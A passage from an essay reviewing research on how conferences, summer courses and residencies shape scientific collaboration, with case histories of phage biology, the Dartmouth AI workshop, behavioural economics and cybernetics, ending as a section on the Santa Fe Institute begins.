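Pairs from the cancelled meeting who still published together did so in journals ranked about five places lower, on a list of 149, than would otherwise have been expected. Either conferences help people find better partners, or they let existing partners improve their work face to face. Campos and colleagues tested this using papers on the programme with several authors. If discussion in person were the reason, the storm should have harmed papers with at least two authors due to attend more than papers with only one. They found no such difference, which favours better matching, though their comparison of journals used only 206 published papers.

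The cancellation did not noticeably reduce the total number of papers participants published. They may have written less with one another and more with people who had not been on the programme, although neither estimate is significant on its own. Like the synthesis centres and the Harvard symposia, large conferences seem to affect whom people work with more than how much they produce.

### Talks that people had not planned to hear

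Defenders of large conferences often say that the value of these meetings lies in the ideas people come across by chance. The hurricane isn't a direct test of this claim, because it cancelled the banquets as well as the talks. *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of the talks at 25 computer science conferences.

Attendees at these conferences used a scheduling app called Confer to mark the papers they liked. When two of those papers were presented at the same time, an attendee could hear only one, so the average chance of hearing each was a half. With three papers, it was a third. Everyone could still read all the papers online. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared people who had a conflict for a given paper with people who had none, adjusting for how readily each person cites papers in general.

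Within two years, people cited 2.4 percent of the papers they had liked if they had no opportunity to hear the talk, and a full opportunity to hear it added 1.5 percentage points. For other papers in the same sessions, which people had not marked but might sit through out of politeness, the baseline was 0.4 percent and the opportunity added 0.5 points, more than doubling the rate. The researchers estimate that these unplanned encounters account for 30.5 percent of the extra citations that the talks produced.

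Conferences spread ideas that people weren't looking for, but mostly ideas close to their own work. Teplitskiy and colleagues used a language model to measure the distance between each paper and the attendee's publications over the previous five years, then divided the papers into quarters by distance.

| Distance from the attendee's own work | Papers they had liked | Other papers in the session |
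|---|---|---|
| Nearest quarter | +2.7 points | +1.9 points |
| Second quarter | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Third quarter | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Farthest quarter | +1.0 | −0.1 |

None of the figures in the last two rows is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even the farthest quarter consists of computer science papers, most of them from two conferences on how people use computers. A talk by an economist or a neuroscientist would usually be even farther away. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that it may therefore be hard to spread distant ideas at interdisciplinary events.

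That warning may be too pessimistic, because the method measures the opportunity to hear a talk rather than attendance. People may have gone for coffee when a distant topic came up. If so, the low figures reflect avoidance of such talks, not a lack of influence on those who stayed. The choice of format matters here because skipping a talk is easier at a conference with parallel sessions than at a meeting of thirty people in one room, where everyone notices who is missing.

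Another weakness of the method is that people create their own conflicts. Someone who marks three papers in one time slot may care less about each than someone who marks only one, and so would be less likely to cite them even without a conflict. Allowing for each person's general habits does not fully solve this, because the same person may be choosier in one slot than in another.

### How the Gordon Conferences policed conversation

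The Gordon Research Conferences run for about a week at a remote site, with only one session at a time, and nobody may record the talks. The early rules also forbade note-taking. According to Norman Hackerman, a chemist who attended for many years, Gordon's original idea was that people would "talk and walk away", then apply whatever they could remember to their own work.

The organisers studied their meetings unusually closely. Kotsou draws on their archives from 1950 to 1980, when participants filled in evaluation forms and monitors wrote reports on the discussions and the atmosphere. The monitors later adopted a standard ranking system, and the organisers used the results to decide which conferences should continue and who should run them. Gerald Tallman, an adviser from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), saw a further advantage in the research, which was that participants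 who knew about it would probably feel that the planning was rather good. That effect also makes the forms less reliable.

The reports suggest that seclusion need not make people too polite to criticise one another. Monitors wanted forceful questions and sometimes called a session dull when nobody was aggressive. Robert Parry later recalled, with some amusement, that the other researchers "ate me alive" at his first talk. The organisers objected to personal attacks and to a few people dominating the discussion, but otherwise treated confrontation as informal peer review. Kotsou points out that this style favoured people who had learned to argue that way, and that the reports hardly mention female scientists.

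Trust also had limits, even with the secrecy rules. Industrial chemists asked many questions but said little about their own unpublished work. Other participants assumed that the chemists' employers had forbidden them to discuss it, in which case a promise not to quote anyone would have been little help. Some complained that companies released results only after losing interest in them.

Like the Resilience Alliance, the organisers evidently regarded shared leisure as essential to good science, but they were much stricter about what form it took. They approved of tennis and golf but worried about poker, drinking and a "vacation atmosphere", as they called it. Monitors blamed participants' wives for distracting conversation at meals, and some wanted to stop them from coming. At one conference, a proposal to admit only participants lost a vote.

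This is good evidence of what the organisers valued, but it doesn't show that their format worked. On the forms, participants often repeated the organisation's promotional language, and the monitors judged the quality of the discussion without following what people did afterwards.

### What happened after the Gordon Conferences

*Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) used attendance lists to track researchers who went to 15 biology conferences between 1992 and 1995, usually with 80 to 150 participants. It matched the 1,254 attendees with researchers who had not attended but who studied the same topics and had similar experience, output and citations. It then compared both groups' publications over the five years before and after the conferences.

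Matching cannot account for people who attend because they are already looking for a collaborator. Chai and Freeman had planned a better test, comparing attendees with people who were accepted but stayed away, but the organisers' privacy concerns prevented it. They instead used instrumental variables, which affect how likely a person is to attend but have no other influence on the outcome. Their instruments were distance from the venue, career stage and similarity to the typical attendee.

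| Group | Estimated effect on collaboration with other attendees |
|---|---|
| Had already written with another attendee | +19.5% |
| Had never written with another attendee | +9.4% |
| Everyone together | −1.8%, not significant |

The conferences thus seem to have strengthened existing partnerships as well as created new ones. Attendees' total number of collaborations, including those with people who did not attend, rose by only 2.1 percent, not a significant increase.

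The 9.4 percent increase for newcomers applies to the number of joint papers plus one, because Chai and Freeman's regression uses the logarithm of that sum. Newcomers had, by definition, written no papers with other attendees before the conference, so a percentage increase on joint papers alone would still leave them with none. If people who stayed at home wrote almost nothing with attendees, the effect is about 0.09 extra joint papers per person per year, or roughly one a year for every eleven newcomers.

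These estimates depend heavily on the method. Without the instruments, the estimated increase for newcomers was more than tenfold. Oddly, both groups gained while the combined estimate was slightly negative, although the regression for newcomers used only the years after the conference. The instruments are also doubtful, because career stage surely affects whom people write with for reasons unrelated to any conference. Chai and Freeman also suggest that people who live near the venue may help to organise the meeting and so get to know more participants, which means distance has an influence of its own.

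Junior attendees formed 64 percent more collaborations with other participants than senior attendees did, probably because fewer people knew them beforehand. Researchers who had already written with other attendees also formed many more collaborations than those who had not. Bringing the same people back may therefore increase the effect with each meeting, though sociable researchers would show this pattern even if the meetings did nothing.

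Chai and Freeman also interviewed 18 life scientists. One of them, a French epigeneticist, had heard about microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, in a train station on the way to a conference, well before anyone published on them. Attendance lists don't record this kind of benefit.

*The collaborative effect of scientific meetings*, a study of annual symposia on the genomics of milk, reports larger benefits but uses a looser comparison. The symposia bring together scientists from several disciplines and people from industry. The paper compares attendees with randomly selected scientists in the same field and finds that attendees were significantly more collaborative on every measure. Over time, small groups of co-authors merged into a single large network. The paper concludes that merely attending such a meeting has an impact, but people who choose to attend an interdisciplinary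 symposium every year were probably already more collaborative than a random scientist.

### Meeting in person and meeting online

The pandemic forced large and small conferences online, which allowed researchers to compare in-person and online meetings of the same series. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), a paper in *PNAS Nexus* by Emma Zajdela, Daniel Abrams and their colleagues, uses two sets of data. One covers more than 12,000 pairs of participants at nine Scialog conferences, four in person and five online. The other covers more than 250,000 pairs of speakers at three of the American Physical Society's March Meetings, along with the speakers' publication records.

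Assigned conversations led to new teams both in person and online, but they made significantly more difference online, perhaps because they are nearly the only way to meet anyone there. In person, people can make up for a poor schedule by talking over dinner, so organisers need to plan online conversations more carefully. Participants also got to know a larger fraction of the others when they met in person, according to Northwestern Engineering.

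The pandemic is a weaker natural experiment than the hurricane. The hurricane cancelled one conference in one field, while the pandemic also closed laboratories and schools, so scientists who met online in 2021 differed from those who met in person in 2019 in much more than how they met. Comparisons within each conference avoid this problem, because people who were assigned to the same group and people who could have been but weren't had lived through the same year.

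The paper includes both a large conference and small ones, but it doesn't settle which is better because it compares modes of meeting rather than sizes. The Scialog data cover teams that formed at the end of a meeting designed to create them, whereas the physics data link speakers to their publications. The participants also differ. Scialog invites early-career scientists from several fields, while the March Meeting draws physicists who may have known one another for decades.

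### Effects and person-days

The main results for each format look like this.

| Study | What it compares | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | A cancelled conference and one that took place | Writing with another participant | 16% less likely |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | More and less opportunity to hear a talk | Citing the paper within two years | +1.5 points if planned, +0.5 if not |
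| Chai and Freeman | Attendees and matched researchers | Collaborating with an attendee | +9.4% for newcomers, +19.5% for others |
| Zajdela and Landry | Trios with half an hour together and trios with no assigned contact | Applying for a grant as a trio | 22 times the odds |
| Hampton and Parker | Working groups that met more and less in person | Peer-reviewed papers | More papers |

Most of the difference between Scialog's factor of 22 and the 16 percent found by Campos and colleagues comes from the baselines. Very few Scialog trios become a team, even after half an hour together. Campos and colleagues measured whether a participant wrote with anyone on a programme of about four thousand people, and that is fairly common. The size of their effect also depends on which coauthors are counted. The cancellation reduced the chance of writing with any participant by 16 percent, but the chance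 of writing with someone in the same theme by about half.

The comparison groups differ just as much. Campos and colleagues estimate the effect of holding a conference at all, whereas Teplitskiy and colleagues measure only what a talk adds for someone who is already at the conference and can read the paper. The Scialog analysis compares different conversations within one meeting, so it cannot detect any benefit that everyone receives, such as that of a shared dinner.

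Dividing each format's output by the time participants spent seems to give a fairer comparison. A person-day is one participant attending for one day. About 3,000 people present at APSA's four-day meeting, for a total of 12,000 person-days. A three-day Scialog conference with 50 Fellows uses 150, and an average NCEAS working group uses about 275 over all its visits. Combining these figures with each format's output gives the following.

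| Format | Person-days | Recorded result | Person-days per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| APSA meeting | 12,000 | 76 extra pairs of co-authors | About 160 |
| Scialog conference | 150 | About 24 teams applying for money | About 6 |
| NCEAS working group | 275 | About 13 publications | About 21 |

(The Scialog figure is the average for three conferences, which produced 20, 24 and 29 teams.)

The last column would be badly misleading as a ranking. The 76 pairs are an estimate of partnerships that would not otherwise have existed, while the other two rows count everything, including work the same people might have done anyway. An application also takes far less work than a publication, and some of a working group's 275 days are research time its members would have had to spend anyway.

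The number of person-days is approximate. *Catalyzing collaborations (2021)*, an earlier paper on Scialog, notes that about ten senior facilitators attend each conference and that most participants return for the next one in the series. Counting the facilitators raises the total to 180 person-days, and a series of three conferences would use 540. The 12,000 person-days at APSA, meanwhile, also support some 3,000 presentations and a large part of the discipline's hiring. Such conferences already exist, so a funder who sent 40 outsiders to one would add only 160 person-days, about as many as a Scialog uses.

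Some benefits don't appear in any of these columns. *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* (Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes, 2023) distinguishes exchanging information from being socialised into a scientific domain. (This is the sociologist Harry Collins, not Randall Collins, the sociologist who developed the theory of interaction rituals.) An outsider might leave a large conference with no new co-author but with a much better sense of which problems researchers in the field take seriously and whose results they trust. That could make a later collaboration possible, but a count of papers would credit the collaboration to whichever small meeting came next.

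No study seems to have sent similar researchers to either a large conference or a small secluded meeting and measured the same outcome for both. An organiser could do this fairly cheaply. A large conference could invite applications for a three-day retreat just before it, choose among suitable applicants by lottery, and pay for the rest to attend only the conference. Since both groups would attend the conference, any later difference in their joint papers would show what the retreat had added. To compare the two formats as alternatives, the organiser would need a third group, also chosen by lottery, that attended only the retreat.

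## How some gatherings became disciplines and others did not

Two researchers who meet at a conference may write papers together for twenty years without founding a field. A field outlasts its founders only if someone trains newcomers and universities hire them. The origin stories of molecular biology, artificial intelligence, behavioural economics and cybernetics all include a famous gathering. The first three became established in universities, but cybernetics left few departments.

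### A theory of intellectual movements

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare the founders of a new field to political campaigners. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that other researchers resist. Where nobody objects, people can simply publish, and they have no need of a movement. Frickel and Gross make four propositions:

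1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers object to the main tendencies of their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as money, jobs and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can have sustained contact with potential recruits.
4. Its success depends on whether members present their ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns of people already in the field.

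The third proposition is the most relevant to anyone planning a gathering. A summer course puts members in contact with recruits for weeks, and a university laboratory does so for years. A closed meeting of eminent professors may produce better conversation, but it doesn't put members in contact with students looking for a supervisor.

*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview with Frickel, describes the propositions as a starting point rather than the result of a comprehensive analysis. In the interview, Frickel said that ideas win when their "champions strategically organize support for their projects". He accepts that a movement also needs new ideas, but the theory offers no way to tell in advance which ideas are good enough to build a field on.

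### The summer course that trained phage researchers

Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, wanted to understand the nature of the gene. He chose to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, because they multiply quickly. Half an hour after one phage infects a bacterium, about 200 come out. But few people knew how to work with phages, and most of those who did used strains they had isolated themselves, so nobody could combine their results. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty" around 1944, in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of *E. coli*.

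The next year he began teaching the techniques at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island where he had spent most summers since 1941. The course ran from 23 July to 11 August 1945. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) listed six students, including a graduate student in chemistry and a professor of bacteriology. Applicants had to take a test on elementary calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers.

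Students did experiments on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and analysed the results on the days in between. They learned to count phages by diluting a sample, spreading it on a plate of bacteria and counting the clear spots, each of which grew from a single phage. They isolated bacteria that resisted infection and tested them against other phages. Later they measured how long a phage takes to multiply and how many offspring it produces. Several students stayed for much of the summer to do small research projects.

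In the course, the chemist and the bacteriologist learned to do the same experiment on the same phages, and could check each other's results when they got home. The working group, by contrast, divided its work by skill between data processors and theorists.

Delbrück's course ran for 26 summers and taught more than 400 people. At least 30 of the roughly 130 people who attended in the first ten years became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Some would have done so without the course, since they were already keen enough to take a mathematics test. The memoir concludes only that the course must have confirmed their interest.

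Former students also recruited others. The physicist Leo Szilard took the course in 1947. Lark (2015) recalled in an oral history that Szilard later told him to spend a summer on either the phage course or another course at Pacific Grove, California, and that people in Szilard's laboratory then chose the phage course. Without that advice, Lark might have ended up in a different branch of microbiology.

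Other parts of a discipline grew up around the course. Delbrück's first phage meeting, in 1947, drew eight people. By 1950 the laboratory hosted the meeting and had added a course on bacterial genetics (Long Island Biological Association, *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory*, 1950, contents). By the end of the 1960s the meeting filled a 280-seat hall, even after the organisers had divided it by subject (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1969). The courses also produced laboratory manuals, which Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits with spreading the methods to people who had never attended.

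A summer course could train phage researchers, but the money to pay them for the other eleven months came mainly from elsewhere. *The paradox of the phage group* (Creager, 2010) points out that phages are viruses, and that charities fighting polio and cancer were paying for virus research before the federal government funded basic biomedical research on a large scale. The polio charity behind the March of Dimes supported Delbrück's phage project at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

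### Doubts about the phage story

Much of the group's fame rests on *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a volume of essays published by Cold Spring Harbor. Its editors, Cairns, Stent and Watson (1966), wrote in the preface that the book might also commemorate the course's coming of age. *The development of a scientific specialty*, by the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972), also linked the phage group to the origins of molecular biology and helped make the group a standard case for sociologists of science.

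Arun (2024), in *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, describes the 1966 volume as more a celebration of Delbrück than a history. In the book Arun reviews, Summers, a molecular biologist and historian, argues that no single group founded molecular biology, and he includes work from other countries and by lesser-known members of the group. Arun notes, though, that the book's subtitle calls the group "the founders of molecular biology". The crystallographer John Kendrew had objected in the 1960s that the 1966 essays left out the people who worked out the structures of large molecules.

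Summers also describes a drawback of the group's unity. Its members set aside lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium instead of killing it, because it interfered with their plans for molecular biology. Researchers in Paris studied it, and their work led to a Nobel Prize for discoveries about how cells switch genes on and off. The phage treaty made results comparable, but agreeing on what to study also made it easier to ignore other topics.

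Molecular biology would almost certainly have formed without the summer course, because laboratories in Cambridge, London and Paris were approaching the same questions in other ways. The course probably sped up the field's growth in the United States, and it got many biologists interested in counting and statistics, which might otherwise have happened much later.

Delbrück also organised eight workshops, starting in 1965, on *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light. The National Academy of Sciences' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* records that each lasted about two months and that they attracted more than 100 people in all. They had the same leader and site as the phage course, nearly as many people per session, and more time together. But *Phycomyces* research remained a small specialty, probably because few biologists needed to know how this fungus senses light, whereas results from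 phages applied to genes in general.

### What happened at Dartmouth in 1956

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, wanted to bring together the people who were trying to make machines think. With Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Claude Shannon of Bell Labs and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, he asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten people for two months. They conjectured that researchers could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. History of Information dates the proposal to 31 August, and they sent it two days later. The foundation gave them about half the money they requested and called the project "a modest gamble".

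*Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* is the fullest account of the summer. Grace Solomonoff wrote it using the notes of her husband, Ray, and another participant, Trenchard More. According to the notes, the project lasted about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August, rather than the six given in many histories.

In May, McCarthy expected six people to stay for the whole summer, three for four weeks and two for two weeks, but only he, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Solomonoff listed twenty people who came at some point, but many stayed for a day or less, and a typical session drew between three and eight. Only four people came in the week of 16 July, and even Minsky is missing from More's attendance record for that week. McCarthy later blamed the small grant and people's other commitments.

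The participants also never agreed on a group project. On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy asked about working on chess. Minsky was "very much against" it and preferred geometry, Arthur Samuel of IBM thought checkers would work just as well, and several others said they would go along without enthusiasm. McCarthy then missed the deadline for a September symposium where he had hoped to present the summer's work.

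Still, the three people who stayed did change one another's minds. Minsky had been trying to make neural networks learn, but he later wrote that Solomonoff's ideas about predicting sequences of symbols "completely replaced my older approach". Solomonoff asked McCarthy how to predict the next symbol in a long sequence. The next day McCarthy asked him to imagine finding a computer in an old house that had printed the whole sequence so far, and whether he wouldn't bet on the next symbol it printed. This helped lead Solomonoff to algorithmic probability, a theory that gives more weight to predictions from shorter programs. Grace Solomonoff's account concentrates on her husband's part in the summer, but Minsky's statement supports her. Ray was less impressed at the time, noting that the project "wasn't very suggestive" and that he had met some interesting people.

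The most influential work at the Dartmouth workshop owed little to the time participants spent there together. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came only briefly, bringing the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program they had been developing with Cliff Shaw for months. The program became a model for early AI because it manipulated symbols and used rules of thumb to decide what to try next.

### Laboratories and military money

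Artificial intelligence developed as a field in university laboratories. McCarthy and Minsky started an AI group at MIT in the late 1950s, McCarthy founded another at Stanford in the 1960s, and Newell and Simon built up a third at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Unlike the Dartmouth summer, these laboratories had computers, salaries and doctoral students who stayed for years.

The American military paid for much of this, especially through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In 1963 ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million for a computing project that absorbed the AI group, nearly 300 times the $7,500 that Rockefeller had spent on Dartmouth. Nobody seems to have calculated what share of early AI research depended on military money, but there are signs that it was large. In 1969 Congress required ARPA's basic research to have a direct connection to a military function, which Grace Solomonoff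 reports cut off valuable civilian work.

The leaders of all three laboratories had been at Dartmouth, but they would very probably have gone on to study machine intelligence without it. Newell and Simon arrived with a working research programme, and McCarthy and Minsky already knew each other well enough to organise the summer workshop together. With ARPA's money and better computers, a similar field would have formed within a few years.

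Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls the project "the birth of this field of research", while a sceptic whom Grace Solomonoff quotes calls it "a piece of AI mythology". The sceptic is closer to the truth about the research, but McCarthy did give the field its name. He chose it partly to avoid "cybernetics", which he associated with analogue feedback and with Norbert Wiener, whom he did not want to accept as a guru or have to argue with. The shared name made it easier for people in different laboratories to see themselves as part of one field.

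### The year at Stanford and the money that followed

Behavioural economists study how people's decisions depart from the rational choices that standard economics assumes. In the mid-1970s Richard Thaler, an economist without tenure, was keeping a list of such departures but had no theory to explain them. In 1976 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told him about Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had shown that people make predictable errors of judgement. Thaler read their work and obtained a draft of prospect theory, their account of how people weigh gains and losses.

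Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler all spent 1977–78 at Stanford. Only Kahneman was a fellow at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), though short accounts credit the Center with bringing the three together. According to CASBS, Tversky had a visiting post in Stanford's psychology department. Thaler heard that they were coming and persuaded the health economist Victor Fuchs to give him a job at a research office down the hill from the Center. Thaler had arranged his year around talking to them, so this was not the kind of chance meeting that institutes advertise.

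The fellowship gave Kahneman time to talk with Thaler on long walks in the hills. Thaler recalled that they were "equally ignorant and curious about each other's fields". They taught each other how people in their professions think and what evidence convinces them. Knowing what evidence convinces people in the field was especially useful to someone who wanted to persuade economists.

Kahneman later wrote to the Center's director that CASBS "is where behavioral economics took shape". He may have been generous because of whom he was writing to, but Thaler also calls his year there the most important of his life and says he decided then to go "all in". Prospect theory would have appeared without the residence, because Kahneman and Tversky had been refining it for years. Thaler would probably have pursued his list as well, but he might not have formed the close working relationship with Kahneman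 on which the next ten years depended.

Eric Wanner, a psychologist who joined the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in 1982, wanted to pay for more work of this kind. In advice quoted by the Russell Sage Foundation, Kahneman told him that nobody could honestly spend a large sum on such a project. Kahneman added that supporting psychologists who wanted to influence economics would be futile, because the people who needed help were economists willing to be influenced. Wanner's first grant therefore paid for Thaler to spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver.

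That grant must have come from Sloan, although Kahneman attributed it to Russell Sage and dated the visit to 1983–84. socialscience.international's *Richard Thaler* puts Thaler in Vancouver in 1984–85, and Wanner did not become president of Russell Sage until 1986, according to AAPSS's *About Eric Wanner*.

In June 1986 the new group met its critics at a conference in Chicago. Wanner remembered some of the papers as attempts to laugh behavioural finance out of existence. But *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022) reports that the journal issue on the same debate prompted Thaler to start a column on anomalies in a widely read economics journal. The column reached far more economists than the conference had.

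Russell Sage joined the programme in 1986 and in 1992 replaced it with a smaller body, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, which promoted the field but also acted as its gatekeeper. Also in 1992, Thaler and Robert Shiller launched a working group at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER 2017). In 1994 Russell Sage started a two-week summer workshop, another of Kahneman's ideas, for about 30 advanced graduate students and junior faculty. Its graduates include David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, who became leaders of the field.

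The workshop resembles the phage course in length and purpose, and its results are open to the same doubt, because organisers who choose promising young economists should expect some of them to become famous anyway. But the workshop let a student whose department had no behavioural economist meet thirty people with the same interest, which may have made it easier to choose an unfashionable subject.

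In the 25 years to about 2011, Russell Sage spent $8.3 million on behavioural economics. That is less than half of what the National Science Foundation spent in six years on iUTAH, the Utah water project.

### A second year at Stanford

CASBS tried for several years to assemble a group of behavioural economists and succeeded in 1997–98. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein, Drazen Prelec and Matthew Rabin came as fellows, and Thaler joined them for half the year. They met weekly to discuss drafts and invited 13 outside speakers. Camerer thinks that the year probably tripled the speed at which they finished many of their papers, and that by about 1998 or 2000 there was enough good work to fill a doctoral course.

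These are fond recollections, and the friends had worked together before. Most specifically, Thaler and Loewenstein credit that year's conversations with the ideas behind *Nudge*, the 2008 book on steering people's choices without restricting them. Loewenstein doubts that the field would have influenced public policy in the same way without those conversations. The residence may have affected the form of that influence, but the shift towards policy was already under way, because Russell Sage had decided in 1992 to redirect its money there.

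Some results took so long to appear that an evaluation in 2000 would have missed them. Camerer says the group was already thinking about the brain in 1997, but its work on neuroeconomics, which uses brain research to study economic decisions, emerged only seven or eight years later.

### The behavioural economists who came earlier

Behavioural economics began decades before Thaler started working on it. George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, used the term by 1947. Herbert Simon started a behavioural programme at Carnegie in the 1950s and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. By 1982 researchers in this broader tradition had journals and a society, but they remained marginal within economics. Even those at the same university did not necessarily form a community. Svorenčík and Truc cite a finding that Michigan alone had four programmes joining economics and psychology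 in the 1950s and 1960s, and that these worked largely independently.

The historians whom Svorenčík and Truc discuss give several reasons why the later group did better. Its members kept rational choice as the benchmark for how people ought to decide and built mathematical models of how they actually do, whereas Simon rejected the standard theory. They published in leading economics journals and avoided specialist ones. They also arrived at a better time. Simon criticised economics when economists were confident in its foundations, but by the 1980s economists were finding anomalies and turning towards empirical work. All three explanations are plausible, and comparing two groups cannot show which mattered most.

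The comparison suggests that something like behavioural economics would have emerged without the year at Stanford, because other economists were finding the same anomalies. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott at Caltech tried to discredit a result from psychology called preference reversal, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They paid their subjects and removed what they saw as flaws in the psychologists' methods, but the reversal persisted. In Germany, Reinhard Selten had been running economic experiments since the late 1950s. But without Thaler and the two foundations, this work might have stayed within experimental economics, with less psychology in it and less influence on policy.

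Even so, recognition came slowly. The standard classification of economics papers had no code for behavioural economics until 2008, thirty years after the walks at Stanford. By then universities in several European cities were setting up centres and graduate programmes. American economists without European co-authors wrote about 75 percent of papers in the field in the 1980s, but only 30 percent by the end of the 2010s.

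### Ten conferences on cybernetics

Wiener defined cybernetics as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. Cyberneticians looked for similar feedback loops in brains and societies.

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, held ten conferences on these subjects between 1946 and 1953, mostly at a hotel in New York. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them. About twenty regular members attended, with a few guests each time. The members included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, so the disciplines were much further apart than in most ecological working groups.

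The format was a good one by the standards of the earlier evidence on small meetings. Members met repeatedly and talked informally about unfinished work. Each conference lasted two or three days, so someone who attended all ten spent 20 to 30 days with the group, compared with 9 to 20 for a member of a typical NESCent working group. The meetings were also exciting. Mead recalled being so absorbed at an early one that she did not notice she had broken a tooth until the meeting ended.

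Bateson applied cybernetic ideas to the study of families and mental illness, and the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson applied feedback to ecosystems. McCulloch, Shannon, Ross Ashby and Julian Bigelow all attended Macy conferences and later took part in the Dartmouth project. But it's hard to separate the effect of the conferences from that of Wiener's popular 1948 book, *Cybernetics*, which reached many people who had never met a member of the group.

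Few universities founded cybernetics departments, at least in the United States. Heinz von Foerster, who edited the conference proceedings, ran a laboratory at the University of Illinois from 1958 until it closed in the mid-1970s. The University of Reading in Britain had a cybernetics department. The Soviet Union was the main exception. Its government first denounced cybernetics and then founded institutes for it, including a large one in Kyiv.

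One reason is that most members were established researchers with disciplines to return to. The conferences had no course for beginners, and a student inspired by Wiener's book to become a cybernetician had no obvious place to apply. Wiener also broke with McCulloch, a fellow leader, in the early 1950s. The historian Ronald Kline adds in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) that cybernetics meant different things to different groups and lost prestige in America as popular writers took it up. Meanwhile, AI researchers were pursuing some of the same problems under a new name and with ARPA's money.

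The foundation wanted people from different disciplines to talk to one another and does not seem to have been trying to found a new discipline, so it would be unfair to call the conferences a failure. Feedback is now such an ordinary idea that few people who use it think of themselves as cyberneticians. Researchers took up some of the group's questions again in the 1980s under the name of complexity science.

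### How well the theory fits the four cases

| | Phage research | AI | Behavioural economics | Cybernetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-status critics | Some | Some | Mainly psychologists | Many |
| Money and posts | Health charities, then government | Military, on a large scale | Two foundations, on a small scale | Few outside the Soviet Union |
| Regular contact with recruits | Summer course | University laboratories | Summer workshop | Little |
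| Appeal to insiders | Quantitative methods for biologists | A new name and working programs | Rational choice kept as a standard | Broad, but different for each discipline |

The proposition about status fits only loosely. Wiener and von Neumann were eminent, but McCarthy was an assistant professor and Thaler had no tenure. Both found better-known supporters, including Shannon at Dartmouth and Kahneman and Tversky at Stanford. If such support counts, the proposition is hard to refute, since almost any movement can find one famous sympathiser. Frickel and Gross use status to explain why movements emerge, not why they last, so the decline of cybernetics does not count against the proposition.

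Resources clearly helped, but success also makes it easier to raise money. ARPA, for example, funded AI partly because early programs were impressive. The sum can be modest if it pays for the right things, as it did in behavioural economics. Kahneman's advice to support receptive economists cost little and directed the money to the discipline where the resistance was.

Of the factors in the table, recruitment most clearly separates cybernetics from the other three fields. But Delbrück's *Phycomyces* workshops also brought in newcomers for weeks at a time, so regular contact with recruits does not guarantee a large field. The pattern may also result partly from success, since students prefer subjects that seem promising.

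Whether an idea resonates is the hardest factor to judge fairly, because historians already know which ideas caught on. Behavioural economics is a rare case where we can check for this hindsight. Svorenčík and Truc describe a 1984 survey in which behavioural economists were still debating whether to "chip away at" the mainstream or add to it, and whether to start their own journals. The later group therefore had real alternatives and chose its strategy before anyone knew how it would turn out. The outcome also fits a related model in *New academic fields as social movements*, in which a new field gains legitimacy partly by following the norms and standards of its established neighbours.

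Four famous cases cannot show how often such strategies fail. Frickel told Muehlhauser that the field needs explicitly comparative studies, and wanted to use publication data to identify movements across many disciplines. A historian could start with gatherings that shared a host and a format. The Macy Foundation ran conference series on other subjects in much the same style, and Cold Spring Harbor now offers 30 advanced courses, according to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor*. The historian could then count the posts, journals and doctoral programmes in each subject twenty years after its first meeting, to see how much the outcome depends on the subject when the format stays the same.

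## The Santa Fe Institute and complexity science

The Santa Fe Institute, founded in New Mexico in the 1980s, took up some of the questions that the cyberneticians had left open. It studies complex systems, such as economies, ecosystems and immune systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict from that of their parts. People who want to start an interdisciplinary centre often name it as their model, and dozens of centres around the world now work on similar problems. But few universities award degrees in complexity science, and most of its practitioners still consider themselves physicists, biologists or geographers. The institute is therefore a good case for asking whether a gathering has to found a discipline to be worth its cost.

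### From Los Alamos to a rented convent

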